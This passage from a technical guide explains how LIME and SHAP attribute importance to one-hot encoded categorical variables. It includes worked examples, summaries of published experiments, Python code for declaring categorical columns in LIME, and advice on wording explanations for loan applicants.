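| Second | +0.25 | −0.09 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Ridge penalty | +0.12 | −0.01 | +0.05 | 0.16 | 0.47 |
| Lasso penalty | +0.10 | 0.00 | +0.06 | 0.16 | 0.50 |

The SHAP total is the same for all four models because it equals the output for A (0.70) minus the average output (0.54). The individual SHAP values still vary. For example, "C is 0" gets +0.04 in the first model and nothing in the second.

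LIME's totals vary because its attributions ignore how often each category occurs. Suppose a feature has n categories, and we add a constant k to every category's weight and subtract it from the intercept, which leaves all real predictions unchanged. LIME's attribution for the person's own category rises by k, and each of the other n − 1 attributions falls by k, so the total falls by (n − 2) × k. With 15 occupations, adding 0.01 to every weight lowers the total by 0.13. With two categories the total doesn't change, which is why the two smoking lines add up to −0.15 in all three versions of the smoker model.

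Simply adding up LIME's attributions could mislead an auditor. The two lending models described earlier put Black applicants at the same disadvantage, but the three race attributions for a White applicant add up to +0.2 in the first model and 0 in the second.

### A weighted total for LIME

A better total follows from what LIME reports when it receives the variable as a single categorical column. For an additive model, that attribution is the output for the person's own category minus the average output for the others, weighted by their frequencies. Let q(v) be the share of category v among the other categories. In a linear model, the output for each category is the category's weight plus a part common to all categories. The shares add up to 1, so the common part cancels:

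single attribution = weight of own category − sum of q(v) × weight of v.

With separate columns, LIME reports the own category's weight as it is and the other weights with their signs reversed. The same number is therefore

attribution of the true column + sum of q(v) × attribution of the false column for v.

In the A/B/C example, B makes up 60 percent of the other values and C makes up 40 percent.

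- First model: 0.30 + 0.6 × (−0.10) + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.32
- Second model: 0.50 + 0.6 × (−0.30) + 0.4 × 0.00 = 0.32

Both match the 0.32 that LIME gives a single same-value indicator. The formula also works if the analyst dropped a reference category, whose missing column counts as zero.

The weighted total is twice the SHAP total of 0.16 because the two methods use different comparison groups. SHAP compares A with the average over all rows, including the half that have A, while LIME compares A only with the rows that don't have it. In an additive model, LIME's single attribution is the SHAP value divided by the share of rows that don't have the person's category. If two variables both have a SHAP value of 0.02, but 90 percent of rows have the person's category in one and 10 percent in the other, LIME gives them 0.20 and 0.022. The two methods can therefore rank variables differently even when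 both are working correctly.

Calculating the weighted total requires the attributions of all the variable's columns, but published explanations often leave some out. *Induction of Non-Monotonic Logic Programs to Explain Boosted Tree Models Using LIME* (Shakerin and Gupta, 2018) shows the top three lines of an explanation for a patient predicted to have heart disease. One line is for "thal_7", a column that indicates one result of a thallium test and is false for this patient. The false value counts towards "healthy", which makes medical sense because a 7 strongly suggests disease. But the test's other columns are not among the three lines, so a reader can't work out the test's total effect.

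LIME's binning can also make the total wrong. By default, a column that is 1 in more than 75 percent of the rows gets an attribution of zero. If A had 80 percent of the rows and B and C kept their 60:40 ratio, the weighted total for the first model would be 0.02 instead of 0.32. With binning turned off, the attributions are slopes per standard deviation, so the user has to convert them back to weights before adding them.

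Weighting reduces the noise from rare categories. If a category occurs in one of 300 rows and the black box's outputs have a standard deviation of 0.4, its attribution has a standard error of about 0.10. A plain total includes all of that noise. In the weighted total, the attribution has a weight of less than one percent if fewer than two thirds of the rows share the person's own category. Weighting doesn't help a person whose own category is rare, because the column for that category always counts in full.

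### Trees

The derivation assumes that turning on a column has the same effect whatever the other columns contain, which isn't true of most trees. We can return to the third-class passenger and the two trees that make the same predictions for every real passenger but different predictions for one in both first and third class. We now assume that the three classes are equally common and that LIME weights all rows equally.

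| | Tree 1 | Tree 2 |
|---|---|---|
| LIME: is third class | −0.433 | −0.200 |
| LIME: is not first class | −0.267 | −0.500 |
| LIME, plain total | −0.700 | −0.700 |
| LIME, weighted total | −0.567 | −0.450 |
| LIME, class as one column | −0.500 | −0.500 |
| SHAP: is third class | −0.267 | −0.150 |
| SHAP: is not first class | −0.067 | −0.183 |
| SHAP total | −0.333 | −0.333 |
| SHAP, class as one column | −0.333 | −0.333 |

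The weighted total is too large for one tree and too small for the other. The plain total is the same for both only because first and third class are equally common, which makes the prediction for the impossible passenger cancel out. That total, −0.70, is also wrong, because it is the difference between third class and first class and leaves out second class.

SHAP's values for individual columns also depend on the tree. "Is third class" has the larger value for tree 1, and "is not first class" has the larger value for tree 2. To measure the third-class column's contribution on its own, SHAP sets that column to 1 and takes the first-class column's value from a background passenger. If that passenger travelled first class, the result is the same impossible row that LIME creates.

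The SHAP totals are correct here only because the model uses no variable other than class and SHAP's values must add up to the whole gap. Suppose instead that the model uses the tree only for adults and gives every child the same probability, and that half the passengers in each class are adults. For an adult in third class, the SHAP values of the class columns add up to −0.239 with tree 1 and −0.258 with tree 2. If SHAP treats class as one feature, it gives −0.250 for both. Splitting class into columns also distorts the value for age, which shifts by the opposite amount because the overall total is fixed.

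The errors are small in this example, but they can be larger in practice. Amoukou, Salaün and Brunel (2021), in *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models*, call adding up the SHAP values of encoded columns "generally not justified and false". They trained a random forest on four categorical variables from the Adult census data and compared the totals with values computed for whole variables. The ranking of the variables differed for 10 percent of 5,000 people. In a simulated example with a three-value category, the category's total changed sign depending on the encoding and often had the opposite sign from the correct value.

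Their paper deals with conditional SHAP, which fills in unrevealed features only from rows that match what SHAP has already revealed. Once it has revealed that a passenger is in third class, the first-class column has to be 0, so impossible passengers never occur and both trees get the same values. But avoiding impossible rows isn't enough to make the total correct. In the example with adults and children, if the analyst drops the second-class column, the conditional values for class add up to −0.235, again instead of −0.250. The remaining error comes from splitting one variable into several features, which changes how SHAP shares out the interaction between class and age. *The Shapley Value of coalition of variables provides better explanations* (Amoukou, Brunel and Salaün, 2021), an earlier version of the work, states that its analysis covers both conditional and ordinary SHAP.

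### Treating a variable's columns as one feature

*On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* also calls simply adding the attributions a "common misconception" and proves that a related quantity, the Owen value, gives the right answer. SHAP averages over every order of revealing the features, while the Owen value uses only the orders that keep each variable's columns together.

SHAP can reveal the three columns for first class, third class and age in six orders. In two of them, it reveals age between the two class columns, when the passenger's class is only partly specified. The Owen value leaves out these two orders. The paper proves that, for any model, the Owen values of a variable's one-hot columns add up to the SHAP value of the original variable. In the example, the total is −0.250 for both trees. The individual Owen values can still depend on impossible rows, so only the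 total is safe to report.

It is simpler to get the same total by having SHAP reveal all of a variable's columns at once. Seldon's notebook on an income model does this by passing KernelSHAP a list of each variable's columns. KernelSHAP then takes all the occupation columns from the same background person, so exactly one occupation applies. The R and Python package described in *shapr* (2025) has a similar option that lets the user supply a named list of feature groups.

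Grouping also makes the estimates more precise. The 49 columns in the Seldon notebook come from 12 original features, which can be revealed or hidden in 4,096 combinations. KernelSHAP's default of about 2,100 samples is roughly half that number. With 49 separate columns, there are more than 500 trillion combinations.

For 128 people, Seldon compared grouping with adding up the separate SHAP values, and both methods ranked the 12 features in the same order. This is weak evidence that adding works in general. The notebook explains the log-odds of a logistic regression, which are additive in the features, so the two methods should agree apart from sampling noise. In a companion notebook, Seldon gave KernelSHAP the original columns and moved the encoding into the prediction function. For 26 people, this also produced the same ranking as grouping.

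The first notebook ranks race last by estimated SHAP values but sixth by what it calls exact values. It attributes the difference to the small background sample and the uneven distribution of race. A likelier cause is that the code for the exact values multiplies each coefficient by the column's value without subtracting the column's average. This makes the dropped category the baseline, so each White person gets the full coefficient of the White column. SHAP gives them much less because its baseline is the average, and about 85 percent of the training rows are White.

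Grouping doesn't help when opposite effects cancel, because a grouped SHAP value can then be zero, just like LIME's single attribution. Grouping also doesn't prevent unlikely combinations of different variables, such as Patel's example of a 17-year-old with a doctorate.

### What experiments show about changing the representation

Hwang and colleagues tested how SHAP results change when race is categorized differently. They used 2018 census data on 46,144 people in Virginia to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. In one set of tests, they kept one category, such as White or Asian, merged all the others into "rest", and retrained the model each time.

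The average SHAP value of race fell with every such merger. For White versus rest, the average fell only slightly, but race was the most important feature for far fewer people. For Asian versus rest, both measures fell sharply, but among the few people for whom race still ranked first, its average value was higher than before the merger. In separate tests that left the trained model unchanged, the paper also reports that putting White people in one category with Asian or Black people can bring the importance of race close to zero.

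Merging categories in the A/B/C example can have this effect. Suppose an analyst merges A and B, and the retrained model returns their weighted average, 0.625, for both. The SHAP value for an instance of A falls from 0.16 to 0.085, because the merged category is closer to the overall average. But LIME's single attribution rises from 0.32 to 0.425, because C is now the only category left to compare with. A finding about merged categories in SHAP may therefore not hold for LIME.

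Hwang and colleagues also grouped ages into bins and retrained the model. For some people, age moved by up to 20 places in the importance ranking. The data have only eight features, so the ranking must count one-hot columns separately. A drop of 20 places can therefore mean that age fell behind many columns that encode the same few variables.

Patel compared SHAP and LIME on a random forest trained on the Adult census data. Patel kept the forest fixed but replaced each person's exact age with the midpoint of an age bin. Patel tried three, five and ten bins, either equally wide or with roughly equal numbers of people, and explained the forest's predictions for the same 120 people each time. Both methods use random sampling, so Patel also reran each one on the exact ages to measure how much its age attributions vary by chance. The table shows the median change in the age attribution divided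 by this chance variation.

| Age bins | KernelSHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| 3, equal width | 59.4 | 3.2 |
| 5, equal width | 9.1 | 0.6 |
| 10, equal width | 3.4 | 0.06 |
| 3, equal numbers | 17.0 | 1.15 |
| 5, equal numbers | 9.9 | 0.99 |
| 10, equal numbers | 2.4 | 0.10 |

SHAP's attributions changed by more than the noise in all six cases, and LIME's in only two. This doesn't show that LIME is more reliable, because its attributions varied about five times as much from run to run, even after Patel put both methods on a common scale, and that noise could hide a real effect. SHAP has to distribute any change in the prediction among the features, while LIME's intercept can absorb it. LIME's straight-line fit may also smooth over the steps between bins. Patel's experiment can't separate these explanations.

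LIME's R² can stay almost the same even when its attributions change. The median R² was 0.545 with exact ages and between 0.543 and 0.545 in the other versions, including the one in which the age attribution changed by three times the noise.

Patel's results concern age bins, and neither explainer received the one-hot columns, so the experiment doesn't measure how much those columns change a LIME explanation. Hwang and colleagues used one-hot columns, but only with SHAP.

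Patel's setup would suit a direct test, in which LIME could explain the same forest's predictions for the same 120 people twice, once from the 12 original columns and once from the 106 encoded ones, with several random seeds for each. This would avoid the main limitation of the age experiment, where binning also changed some of the predictions. With one-hot encoding, the forest receives exactly the same information about each real person in both versions, so any difference beyond the noise would have to come from how LIME samples, weights and reports the columns.

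## How should LIME be set up for categorical variables, and how should its numbers be read?

LIME should receive each categorical variable as one column of integer codes, declared as categorical. The prediction function should then one-hot encode each row LIME creates before passing it to the model. This way, every perturbed row has exactly one value for each categorical variable, such as occupation, and the explanation has one line per variable. That line still compares the person's category with an average of all the others, so anyone relying on it should also try the other categories in the model directly.

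### The set-up in code

Suppose the table of workers has a second categorical column, sex, and the user has already trained a model on one-hot columns. In the code below, `train` is the original table, `train_encoded` is its one-hot version, and `model_columns` lists the columns of `train_encoded` in order. The first step replaces the category names with integer codes.

```python
import numpy as np
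import pandas as pd
from sklearn.preprocessing import OrdinalEncoder
from lime.lime_tabular import LimeTabularExplainer

columns = ["age", "hours", "occupation", "sex"]
categorical = ["occupation", "sex"]
positions = [columns.index(c) for c in categorical]
coder = OrdinalEncoder().fit(train[categorical])

def to_codes(table):
    table = table[columns].copy()
    table[categorical] = coder.transform(table[categorical])
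    return table.to_numpy(dtype=float)
```

The encoder numbers the categories of each column from 0 upwards in alphabetical order. LIME uses that number to look up the category's name in a list, so the numbers can't have gaps. Empty cells need a category of their own before encoding. Patel, for example, turned the "?" entries in the Adult census data into a "Missing" category and kept those rows.

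The prediction function reverses the codes and one-hot encodes the result.

```python
def predict(rows):
    table = pd.DataFrame(rows, columns=columns)
    table[categorical] = coder.inverse_transform(table[categorical])
    encoded = pd.get_dummies(table, columns=categorical, dtype=float)
    encoded = encoded.reindex(columns=model_columns, fill_value=0)
    return model.predict_proba(encoded)
```

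`get_dummies` creates columns only for categories that occur in the rows it receives. The `reindex` line adds the missing columns, filled with zeros, and puts all the columns in the model's order. It also removes the reference category's column if the analyst dropped that column during training.

The user then creates the explainer and declares both categorical columns.

```python
explainer = LimeTabularExplainer(
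    to_codes(train),
    feature_names=columns,
    categorical_features=positions,
    categorical_names={i: list(names) for i, names
                       in zip(positions, coder.categories_)},
)
row = to_codes(test)[0]
explanation = explainer.explain_instance(row, predict, num_features=len(columns))
```

The list of categorical columns should include those with only two values, such as gender. In the Titanic notebook, gender got an attribution of exactly zero because nobody had declared it categorical.

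One more line checks that the new function gives the same predictions as before.

```python
assert np.allclose(predict(to_codes(train)), model.predict_proba(train_encoded))
```

This check matters because `reindex` also fills a misspelled column with zeros, which could turn every Sales worker into a worker with no occupation.

The check can't detect an undeclared column, because real rows contain only whole codes. If the user forgets to declare occupation, LIME bins the codes like any other number and draws values slightly below them. With Clerical as 0, Farming as 1 and Sales as 2, it draws about 1.99999 for a Sales worker. The function above cuts off the decimals without a warning, which turns the Sales worker into a Farming worker. Patel's pipeline used a different encoder, which would have turned a fractional code into a row with no occupation. A label such as "1.00 < occupation <= 2.00"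 in the explanation reveals the mistake.

Some models accept categories directly, without one-hot columns. The *Example* guide from metalearners, a library for estimating treatment effects, uses LIME to explain such a model. Its prediction function turns LIME's array back into a data frame and restores the full list of categories for each column. Without that list, categories could get different codes in a batch of rows that lacks one of them.

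Ready-made wrappers can also handle most of this setup. In Salesforce's *LIME for income prediction*, the user names the categorical columns once when loading the data. LIME works with the 14 original columns, and the prediction function expands them to the model's 108 input columns.

### Unlikely combinations remain

This set-up guarantees one value per variable, but LIME still draws each variable independently. Patel calls the set-up "a mitigation, not a fix". In the Adult census data, one column records sex and another records family role, such as husband or wife. If a third of the people are women and 40 percent are husbands, about 13 percent of the perturbed rows will be female husbands.

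Some tables also record the same fact twice. Salesforce's guide keeps two columns for education, one with the name of the level and one with its number. High-school graduates always have a 9 and people with a bachelor's degree always have a 13, but LIME varies the two columns separately, so it can pair a high-school graduate with a 13. Patel removed the number before training the model. If the model needs both columns, the user can leave the number out of LIME's table and have the prediction function look it up from the name.

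The user can also merge two closely linked variables into one. A combined column for sex and family role would contain only the pairs that occur in the data, so LIME couldn't generate a female husband. The drawback is that LIME would give both variables a single attribution, which compares the person's pair with an average of all the other pairs.

### Sampling that follows the data

A more general remedy is to change how LIME creates rows. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, compared three methods on five numerical columns of the Adult data. Adding independent random noise produced impossible values, such as negative capital gains, in 72.86 percent of the rows. Noise that preserved the correlations between columns did no better, at 73.20 percent. This is probably because most people have neither capital gains nor capital losses, and random noise around two zeros makes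 at least one negative three times out of four. LIME's default bins avoid this because they stay within the range of the training data, but with binning off, LIME can produce negative values too.

Burger's third method draws complete records from the 150 training rows nearest to the explained instance, so every sampled row describes a real person. It can't produce a female husband unless the data contain one. But if all 150 neighbours work in Sales, it provides no other occupation to compare Sales with.

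Using real rows also changes what an attribution means. Suppose a model uses only weekly hours and returns 0.1 for short hours, 0.2 for medium hours and 0.5 for long hours. The instance being explained is a worker in Sales with medium hours. A third of workers in Sales and a third of those in other occupations work medium hours. Of the rest, 80 percent of those in Sales work long hours, and 80 percent of those in other occupations work short hours.

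LIME's indicator for hours records only whether a row has medium hours, so the surrogate treats long and short hours the same. Among rows without medium hours, the average output is 0.42 for Sales and 0.18 for other occupations, and the surrogate attributes this difference to occupation. Without the distance weights, Sales gets a coefficient of 2/3 × 0.24 = +0.16, although the model doesn't use occupation. If hours and occupation were drawn independently, the coefficient would be zero.

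I would therefore keep independent draws for finding out how the model uses occupation, even though they produce some unlikely rows. Real rows are better for describing how predictions differ among the people in the data.

The surrogate's fit is not enough to choose a sampling method. Burger also explained a random forest's predictions for 250 people using six columns of the Adult data, four of them categorical. Changing the sampling method changed the surrogate's coefficients without a comparable change in how closely the surrogate matched the forest on new rows.

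Many published variants of LIME change the sampling. *ABLE* (2025) lists GLIME, CALIME and USLIME among them. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, 2026) compares others, including DLIME and MeLIME. DLIME chooses its rows by clustering, which removes the randomness but may miss subtle patterns in the model. MeLIME samples according to the data, but setting it up requires knowledge of the subject.

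### Surrogates that keep the categories apart

None of these sampling methods separates the categories that LIME merges, so the surrogate has to change. *bLIMEy* (Sokol, Santos-Rodriguez et al., 2019) divides methods like LIME into three parts that a user can replace separately: the data representation, the row sampling method and the type of surrogate.

They describe LIME as one-hot encoding a categorical variable and then removing every column that is 0 for the explained instance. For a worker in Sales, only the Sales column remains. A user could instead fit the surrogate with the Clerical and Farming columns and leave out Sales. One-hot columns do no harm here because they are added only after LIME has created rows with exactly one occupation each.

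In the earlier worker example, this surrogate would give −0.08 for Clerical and −0.19 for Farming, both relative to Sales. LIME's single attribution of 0.12 averages the sizes of these two differences. The method needs only an ordinary weighted regression on LIME's rows, but it produces one number for every alternative category, and the numbers for rare categories are noisy.

A decision tree can also show how variables interact. It might split first on whether a mushroom has an odor, then split on habitat only for the odorless ones. Sokol and Flach compared trees with LIME's quartile bins on four datasets. The trees produced far fewer groups, and the outcomes within them were more uniform.

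*LIMETREE* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) fits one tree to the probabilities of several classes at once, so a user can ask why the model chose class A rather than class B. In a test on forest-cover data, the average squared error for the most likely class was 0.006 with a tree and 0.059 with LIME. The user can train the tree on the original table instead of on LIME's indicators. But if the table stores categories as integer codes, common tree software would split them by size and group categories that are next to each other in the alphabet. One-hot columns avoid this, again provided that LIME samples from the original column.

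Tree surrogates also have drawbacks. *LIMETREE* warns that the rules for tabular data can become long and hard to understand, and it can't guarantee that the tree matches the model exactly. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos compared three kinds of surrogate for neural networks trained on eight datasets. The numbers are R² scores, and the neural tree in the last column is a decision tree with gradual splits instead of sharp ones.

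| Dataset | Linear | Decision tree | Neural tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Iris | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Wine | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Digits | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| Covertype | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| California Housing | 0.30 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Diabetes | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.92 |
| Ames Housing | 0.87 | 0.51 | 0.71 |

Decision trees fit better than linear surrogates on six datasets but much worse on the other two. Neural trees fit better than ordinary trees on all eight, but they take more computing time, and their explanations varied more between runs on several datasets. Most of these datasets contain only numerical measurements, so the comparison gives little evidence about categorical variables.

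*Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) replaces the surrogate. Its method groups people for whom the same variables matter and measures how much worse predictions in each group become without a given variable. An analyst could remove all the occupation columns together, which would avoid the one-hot problem. But the method requires the true outcomes and a new model for each variable it leaves out. It also doesn't show whether working in Sales raises or lowers a prediction.

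For most purposes, LIME is enough if the user declares the categorical columns properly and also tests the other categories. A tree is worth the extra effort when the effect of one variable clearly depends on another.

### How to read three common lines

| Line | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| odor=foul: +0.24 | Among LIME's altered mushrooms, the probability of "poisonous" is on average 24 points higher with a foul odor than with the other odors taken together. | If this mushroom had no odor, its probability would be 24 points lower. |
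| class_deck crew <= 0.00: −0.24 | Among LIME's altered passengers, the predicted chance of survival is on average 24 points lower with the deck crew column off than with it on. | This man had a low chance because he was not in the deck crew. |
| occupation=Sales: 0.00 | The model's average output is about the same for Sales as for the other occupations taken together. | The model ignores occupation. |

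When a line has an equals sign and a category the person has, it compares that category with a mixture of all the others. Naming the most common alternative helps, because it usually affects the result most. For the mushroom, this was no odor, and removing the odor lowered the probability by 0.30 rather than 0.24. The sentence should keep the words "on average" because LIME also varies the other columns.

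When a line ends in "<= 0.00", the reader should first note that the person is *not* in the named category. A negative number then means that turning the column on raises the output. This describes only the rows LIME generates and doesn't show what would happen if this passenger joined the deck crew.

A weight of **zero** may mean that the effects of different categories cancelled out. If the label of a yes/no column ends in "<= 1.00" and has no lower limit, the zero comes from LIME's binning, and even the sentence in the "correct" column would be wrong. If a variable is missing from the list, the user should ask for all features before drawing a conclusion.

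A nonzero attribution can also mislead, as in the earlier example of a tree that favours only Sales workers with long hours. Amoukou and Brunel report the same difficulty for a model that uses two variables for some people and two different ones for everyone else.

### Checking an explanation that already exists

The labels usually reveal the encoding. "occupation=Sales" suggests a single categorical column, while "occupation_Farming <= 0.00" or "occupation_Farming=0" indicates one-hot columns. A bare "occupation_Farming" means one-hot columns with binning turned off. If the labels have been edited for a report, anyone checking the encoding needs the code or the table that LIME received. Patel recommends recording such preprocessing choices with the explanation.

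If the explanation uses one-hot columns, the checker should collect all the lines for each variable, including any cut off by the ten-feature limit, and find out which reference category, if any, the analyst dropped. The frequency-weighted sum of the lines is reliable only for linear models, so rerunning LIME with the original column is safer and often no harder.

The most informative check is the substitution test from the mushroom example, which needs only the model.

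```python
def substitute(row, position):
    names = explainer.categorical_names[position]
    rows = np.tile(row, (len(names), 1))
    rows[:, position] = range(len(names))
    return pd.Series(predict(rows)[:, 1], index=names)

substitute(row, columns.index("occupation"))
```

This takes one call to the model and has no random error. It shows whether effects cancel, which alternatives matter and whether any of them would change the decision. The checker should ignore results for people who couldn't exist, such as a female husband. The test changes only one variable at a time, so it can miss a rule that depends on two.

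If the substitution results disagree strongly with LIME's attribution, the variable probably interacts with others in the model. The substitution results are the ones to use for a statement about this particular person.

The next check is to repeat the explanation. Each call to the same explainer draws new rows, so a short loop is enough.

```python
runs = [dict(explainer.explain_instance(
            row, predict, num_features=len(columns)).as_list())
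        for _ in range(20)]
pd.DataFrame(runs).agg(["mean", "std"]).T
```

If a line has a mean of 0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.03, a single run may give it the wrong sign. Averaging 20 runs reduces the random error by a factor of about 4.5. Fixing the random seed makes an explanation reproducible but only hides the variation between runs. In Patel's experiment, the top three features usually stayed the same between runs, while the order of the others changed more.

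Averaging many LIME runs can't correct an error that occurs in every run. With one-hot columns, the average precisely estimates a comparison that still includes impossible rows. A surrogate that fits poorly can also produce stable explanations. For California Housing, Bouyahia and Kalogeratos measured a similarity of 0.999 between repeated linear explanations, where 1 means identical proportions, but the R² was only 0.30.

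The last check is how well the surrogate fits the model. LIME returns an R² and the surrogate's prediction for the explained instance, which the checker can compare with the model's prediction. A low R² or a large gap between the two predictions is a reason not to rely on the explanation. A high R² does not guarantee a good fit close to the person, because it covers all of LIME's rows. In a test with artificial data, Burger found that the surrogates' average squared error was 0.109 close to the explained points and 0.054 over the whole sample.

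The encoding with the higher R² can be the more misleading one. Models A and B from the earlier section agree on every real worker. With a single occupation column, R² is about 0.73 because the surrogate merges Clerical and Farming. With one-hot columns, R² is close to 1, but the Farming weight has opposite signs for the two models.

### What to tell the person concerned

Someone refused a loan needs to know what mattered in their own case, and substitution results show this more directly than LIME's attributions do. Suppose a lender requires an estimated 80 percent chance of repayment, and the model gives an applicant in Sales 76 percent. The lender tries some changes to the application.

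| Change to the application | Estimated chance of repayment |
|---|---|
| none | 76% |
| occupation: Clerical | 78% |
| occupation: Farming | 69% |
| occupation: Teaching | 83% |
| loan of $8,000 instead of $10,000 | 85% |

The lender could write: "Our model estimated a 76 percent chance that you would repay the loan, and we require 80 percent. With your other details unchanged, the estimate for a loan of $8,000 would have been 85 percent. Your occupation also affected the result. For the other occupations we tested, the estimate ranged from 69 to 83 percent." Each sentence describes something the lender has tested. The lender doesn't claim that farmers are worse at repaying loans, because the model could be wrong about that. As Burger points out, a surrogate can faithfully reproduce a model's errors.

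"We refused your application because you are not a teacher" would be a poor explanation, even though the estimate for a teacher is above the limit. Most approved applicants aren't teachers either. The explanation also leaves out the loan size, which the applicant could change.

The sentence would have even less support if it came from a LIME line such as "occupation_Teaching <= 0.00", because that line doesn't show whether a teacher with the same details would have received the loan.

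Reasons of the form "not X" are sometimes acceptable. If a model approves only residents of a country, "because you are not a resident" is a sound reason, since changing that fact would change the decision and everyone who was approved is a resident. If a variable has only two values, "not X" names the other value. In both cases, the lender should confirm the effect by substitution before putting the reason in a letter.

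When the category is race or another protected characteristic, the lender should investigate the model if LIME gives a result such as "because you are not White." The lender should then run the substitution test for many applicants, since one person's explanation can't show how the model treats a whole group.
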